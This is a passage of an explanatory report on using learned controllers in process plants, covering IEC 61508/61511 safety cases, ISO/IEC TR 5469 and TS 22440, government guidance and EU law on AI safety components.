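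The successes also come mostly from tasks where operators have time to notice a mistake before it does serious harm. Cooling systems change slowly, and a brief lapse only makes a room or a server warmer. Butadiene is flammable, but the ENEOS policy sets only two valves on a column that operators had run by hand for years. To compare plants, it is more useful to ask what would happen if the policy kept sending the worst command its limits allow than to count successful days. Three months of good operation may be enough to justify using the controller if the worst result is a warm room. If the result could be a release of toxic gas, the company needs evidence that the outside protection works when the policy fails, and none of these records provides it.

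## What safety standards and official guidance accept

Plants keep their interlocks and shutdown systems partly because safety standards call for them. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries, chemical works and paper mills. The committees that wrote these standards did not have learned controllers in mind, but they still determine how much evidence such a controller needs.

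### How a plant builds its safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a plant is safe enough. Under IEC 61511, engineers build it in roughly this order:

1. List the hazards and estimate how often each could cause harm, and how much.
2. Compare that frequency with the one the company can tolerate. The ratio is the required risk reduction.
3. Divide the reduction among the protection layers, and assign whatever the other layers can't provide to the safety instrumented system.
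4. Specify each safety function: what it measures, at what limit it acts, what it does and how fast.
5. Build and test the functions, then keep testing them and compare their performance with the assumptions.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, describes IEC 61508's order of preference for reducing risk. Safer design comes first, then protective devices, then information for users. For the tank, engineers should consider a smaller pump first, then a float switch, then a warning sign.

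Suppose an overflow could injure someone, and the owner will tolerate one in 1,000 years. If the ordinary controller drives the level up to the float switch once in eleven years, the best rate a company can claim under HSE's guidance, the switch has to reduce overflows by a factor of about 88, which is a SIL 1 function. If a learned policy drives the level that high once a year, the factor is 1,000, the top of SIL 2. The policy is given no safety credit in either case, but its failure rate still determines how reliable the switch must be.

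The calculation multiplies two failure rates, so it is valid only if the failures are independent. If they are, a switch that fails on one demand in 100 should limit overflows to about one in 1,140 years. But if one in 20 of the controller's failures comes from a fault that also disables the switch, such as a shared power supply fault, the tank overflows about once in 190 years. This is why IEC 61511 strongly emphasizes separate sensors, logic and valves.

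The standard also requires management of change. Before a company alters anything the safety case relies on, it has to assess the effect, approve the change and repeat the affected tests. Most companies already do this for a new pump or a different alarm limit. A company that uses learned controllers also has to do it for new weights.

### With and without safety credit

How much work this involves depends on where the network sits.

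| | Policy in the ordinary control system | Network inside a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | the policy can't disable the safety function or trigger it more often than assumed | the whole function, from sensor to valve, achieves the required reduction |
| Sensors and valves | may be the ordinary ones | must be independent of ordinary control |
| After retraining | check the assumed demand rate and the limits on the policy's commands | verify and validate the function again |

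Daily retraining, as in the two commercial buildings, is feasible in the first column if fixed limits restrict what any version of the policy can do. In the second column, it would require a new safety approval every day.

IEC 61508's approach to software is also hard to apply to a network inside a safety function. Engineers can measure how often hardware fails because it wears out at random, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. The standard calls these systematic failures and tries to prevent them by recommending development methods that become stricter at higher integrity levels. These methods assume that programmers start from a written specification, but ISO/IEC point out that developers of learned functions rely less on specifications and more on data.

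IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard lists this use as "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. The standard advises against it at SIL 2 to 4. A learned policy that sets a valve is a different use, so the entry neither permits nor bans it. According to ISO/IEC, the established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it.

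### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 is a first attempt to fill this gap. As a technical report it offers information and sets no requirements, so a company can't claim to comply with it in the way it complies with IEC 61511. It covers three relations between AI and safety functions:

- AI performs a safety function.
- A conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls.
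- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The tank with a learned policy and a float switch is an example of the second relation, as are the plants in the previous section.

The report then sorts AI by technology and by use. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains the three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and review a Class I system entirely with existing safety methods. These methods cover only part of the work for Class II and are not enough for Class III. The tank's two-unit network is arguably Class I, because anyone can check it by hand. A large network that nobody can verify would be Class III.

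There are six usage levels:

| Level | Use of AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | makes automatic decisions in a safety system | a network that decides when to shut the emergency valve |
| A2 | works in a safety system without making its decisions | a network that checks the float switch for wear |
| B1, B2 | helps to develop a safety system | a program that writes or tests the shut-off logic |
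| C | is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | a policy whose mistakes make the float switch act more often |
| D | is outside the safety function and can't affect it | a forecast of water demand on an operator's screen |

A learned policy that moves a valve usually belongs at level C, even if it has no safety duty, because it can change how often the safety function has to act. To justify level D, the company would have to separate the policy from the safety function and limit the policy's behaviour enough to rule out such an effect.

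Flehmig and colleagues give an example that fits level D better, a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks into a closed space, one set of neural networks estimates the leak rate, and a second model forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is, so operators can act early. A conventional logic controller shuts everything down when the gas reaches its flammable limit, whatever the forecast.

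The forecasts of hydrogen concentration were wrong by 0.018 on average. If that is a fraction of the air's volume, the error is nearly half of the 4% at which hydrogen becomes flammable, which would be far too large for an automatic shutdown. It may be acceptable for an early warning that comes with an error range. The team tested the models on data from an open-ended channel because no public data exist for a ship. In this design, a forecasting error can't stop the shutdown, but the forecast and the shutdown can share sensors, so a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

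### Five verification problems

TR 5469 lists five problems with verifying and validating AI. All of them arise with learned controllers:

- **No prior specification.** Nobody wrote down the inflow that the tank's network should command at 1.37 m. Engineers can still specify what must never happen, such as a level above 2.0 m, and that is what a proof or a filter uses.
- **Behaviours that can't be separated.** In ordinary code, a programmer can often fix one rule and leave the others alone. Retraining a network to behave better at 1.9 m may change what it does at 0.5 m.
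- **Limited test coverage.** Tests leave gaps between the tested cases. A formal proof can close these gaps for a small network.
- **Unpredictable behaviour.** It is hard to foresee how a network will respond to unfamiliar inputs.
- **Drift.** The plant changes over the years, and old evidence may no longer describe it.

The first problem is the hardest to solve with better analysis of the network, because the weights never contained the missing information. Drift is hard to solve this way for a similar reason, since the change happens in the plant. Progress in formal verification helps most with coverage and predictability.

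ISO/IEC also warn against letting a safety function keep learning in service. Each update moves it further from the version engineers tested, and frequent ordinary data can overwrite what the model learned from rare but critical cases. For systems that can't meet the existing standards directly, TR 5469 suggests dividing the work into three stages, which are roughly data gathering, training and operation. Engineers choose the properties each stage needs and look for ways to show that the stage has them.

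### The supervision function

The report also describes ways to build a safe system around an unreliable AI component. Flehmig and colleagues summarise three:

1. A conventional backup takes over when a detector finds a problem.
2. A supervision function restricts the AI to a safe set of actions by means of constraints.
3. Several AI components vote, or the system combines their outputs.

The first two are known as the Simplex architecture and the safety filter. If engineers rely on the supervision function for safety, it becomes a safety function and has to reach the required integrity level. For the tank, they would have to justify the rule u ≤ 2.0 − h, the level sensor and the inlet valve, but not the network. That is a much smaller task because the rule is one line of arithmetic.

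Voting is weaker evidence because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If three networks each fail on one demand in 100 and fail independently, two or more fail together on about three demands in 10,000. If they always fail on the same demands, the vote fails on one demand in 100, as often as a single network.

### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and the IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can set requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification is needed because existing standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The committees for AI and for functional safety are developing it in a joint working group.

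The specification is unfinished. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. The requirements may change before publication, so a company would be unwise to design a plant around the draft.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for part 1 of the new specification, states that engineers should use the specification together with the applicable functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508 or IEC 61511. The specification keeps the same three relations between AI and safety functions, which means conventional protection around an AI controller will remain a recognised option.

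### Guidance from nine government agencies

Government guidance has appeared sooner. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers both cybersecurity and physical safety.

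The agencies recommend testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic setups with real hardware in the loop, and only then on the working plant. They also want owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, but they give no figures, so each owner has to derive their own. For the tank, the owner might switch to a PID controller whenever the level passes 1.8 m or two level sensors disagree by more than 0.1 m.

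The agencies expect models to drift as production changes. They advise owners to define safe operating bounds, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and watch for unusual behaviour. Owners should also know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. On the tank, this ratio exceeded 1,000 to one for a rare fault.

The guidance encourages owners to explore models and tools that make decisions easier to understand, but calls it "an open question" whether these tools are adequate for operational technology. An owner who follows the guidance therefore can't use an explanation of the network in place of limits and fallbacks.

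The advice on human oversight is harder to apply. The agencies tell owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If so, a person watching a screen is a weak safeguard for a fast process. Approving every command is also impractical when a controller acts every few minutes for years. For AI that changes control logic, the guidance offers a more workable option, in which safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state can trigger human review. Owners also need to make sure operators stay practiced at running the plant manually.

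For fail-safes, the agencies ask owners to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments. That conclusion doesn't cover small control networks, but the agencies also warn that AI in general may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions alone.

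### European law

In the European Union, some of these expectations are becoming law. The two regulations that matter most for learned safety components are the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety rules for machines, and the AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. An amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two apply together and took effect on 27 July 2026.

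| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | the Machinery Regulation, in place of the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | the AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | the AI Act's high-risk rules for safety components of other regulated products, and the deadline for equivalent rules on machinery |

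The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, to assess components that perform a safety function and have "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and range of movement, people must be able to correct it at any time, and it must keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights no longer change after training.

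The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They don't require a mathematical proof about the weights. The European Union says the rules complement product safety law by addressing risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour.

The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards, and the law then presumes that their products meet the corresponding AI requirements. That option is of little use so far. European Parliament Research's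 *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European trade unions in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the result a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, is less alarmed. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it says that the legislators meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the general safety requirements for machines still apply, though much will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation's own rules start in January 2027, so "limbo" is too strong a word for safety functions that learn, but the detailed AI requirements could be missing for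 another year and a half.

Many process controllers will fall outside these rules. A control policy that only reduces steam use, while a separate system handles safety, is generally not a safety component. IEC 61508 has no special status in this law. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that it is not a harmonised European standard, although manufacturers can cite compliance with it as support for a claim that a product is safe.

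Retraining could affect a company's legal duties. AI systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that retrains often will need to know whether new weights count as a significant design change.

### Should AI be inside safety functions at all?

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that engineers should first try to avoid relying on AI for safety. Testing alone can't show that a safety-critical component is reliable enough. The number of failure-free hours needed for the tank's policy suggested the same. Engineers who rely on a network for safety would therefore have to understand or control its inner workings, which rules out the most capable networks. Winther and Fredriksen consider formal verification of large networks impractical. They prefer to use AI to improve performance and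 leave safety to something simpler.

Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways to add AI to an existing plant. In the first, the plant already has an independent safety function. A monitor watches the plant's state and returns control to the old controller if the AI performs badly. They treat a bad AI decision here as a reliability problem, because it may cause a shutdown but not an accident. The company has to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety function.

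That condition isn't sufficient, because a worse controller would also make the safety function act more often. The monitor is meant to prevent this, so the company needs evidence that it does.

In the second arrangement, there is no independent safety function, and the monitor and old controller have to keep the plant safe. The company then has to prove three claims:

1. The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
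2. The old controller can keep the plant safe from that point.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first arrangement but think the second often works if the plant changes slowly enough. On the tank with the long inlet pipe, for example, a monitor that measured only the level would hand over control too late.

One argument for using AI in safety functions is that some hazards are hard to detect without it. A simple rule can't reliably recognise a person in a camera image, although a level switch can protect a tank. ISO/IEC likewise value AI in safety functions for its potential to reduce risk in new ways. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane without AI by following a cable buried in the road, which is simple for the car but would require rebuilding the roads.

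*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes allowing AI in safety functions by treating it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and giving it part of the allowed failure probability that engineers normally reserve for random hardware faults. For example, if a safety function may fail on 1% of demands, and its sensor and valve account for 0.4 percentage points of that, the AI may fail on 0.6% of demands. 500 independent tests without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence.

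The 0.6% applies only if real emergencies resemble the tests, because a network gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. If most real emergencies involve a situation that the network handles wrongly, it could fail on most of them. A formal proof avoids this problem for the inputs it covers, provided the specification is correct, and current tools can produce one for small networks with a few inputs.

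For many process hazards, even a verified network would add little. If the danger is a high level, temperature or pressure, comparing the reading with a fixed limit is enough and is far easier to certify. The case for a network is stronger where the safe limit changes, as it does with the mixture in the polymer reactor described earlier. A fixed limit has to suit the worst mixture, so it may shut down safe batches. A small verified network could estimate the limit for the current mixture, though engineers should first check whether an ordinary formula would do.

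Keeping AI outside the safety function also preserves some of its benefit. Suppose the hydrogen forecast lets operators stop nine out of ten leaks before the automatic shutdown has to act, and the shutdown fails once in 100 demands, independently of the forecast. Accidents then become ten times rarer, but the company can't count that improvement when it decides how reliable the shutdown must be. The company forgoes more of the benefit when no conventional device can detect the hazard, because it then has no simpler safety function to fall back on.
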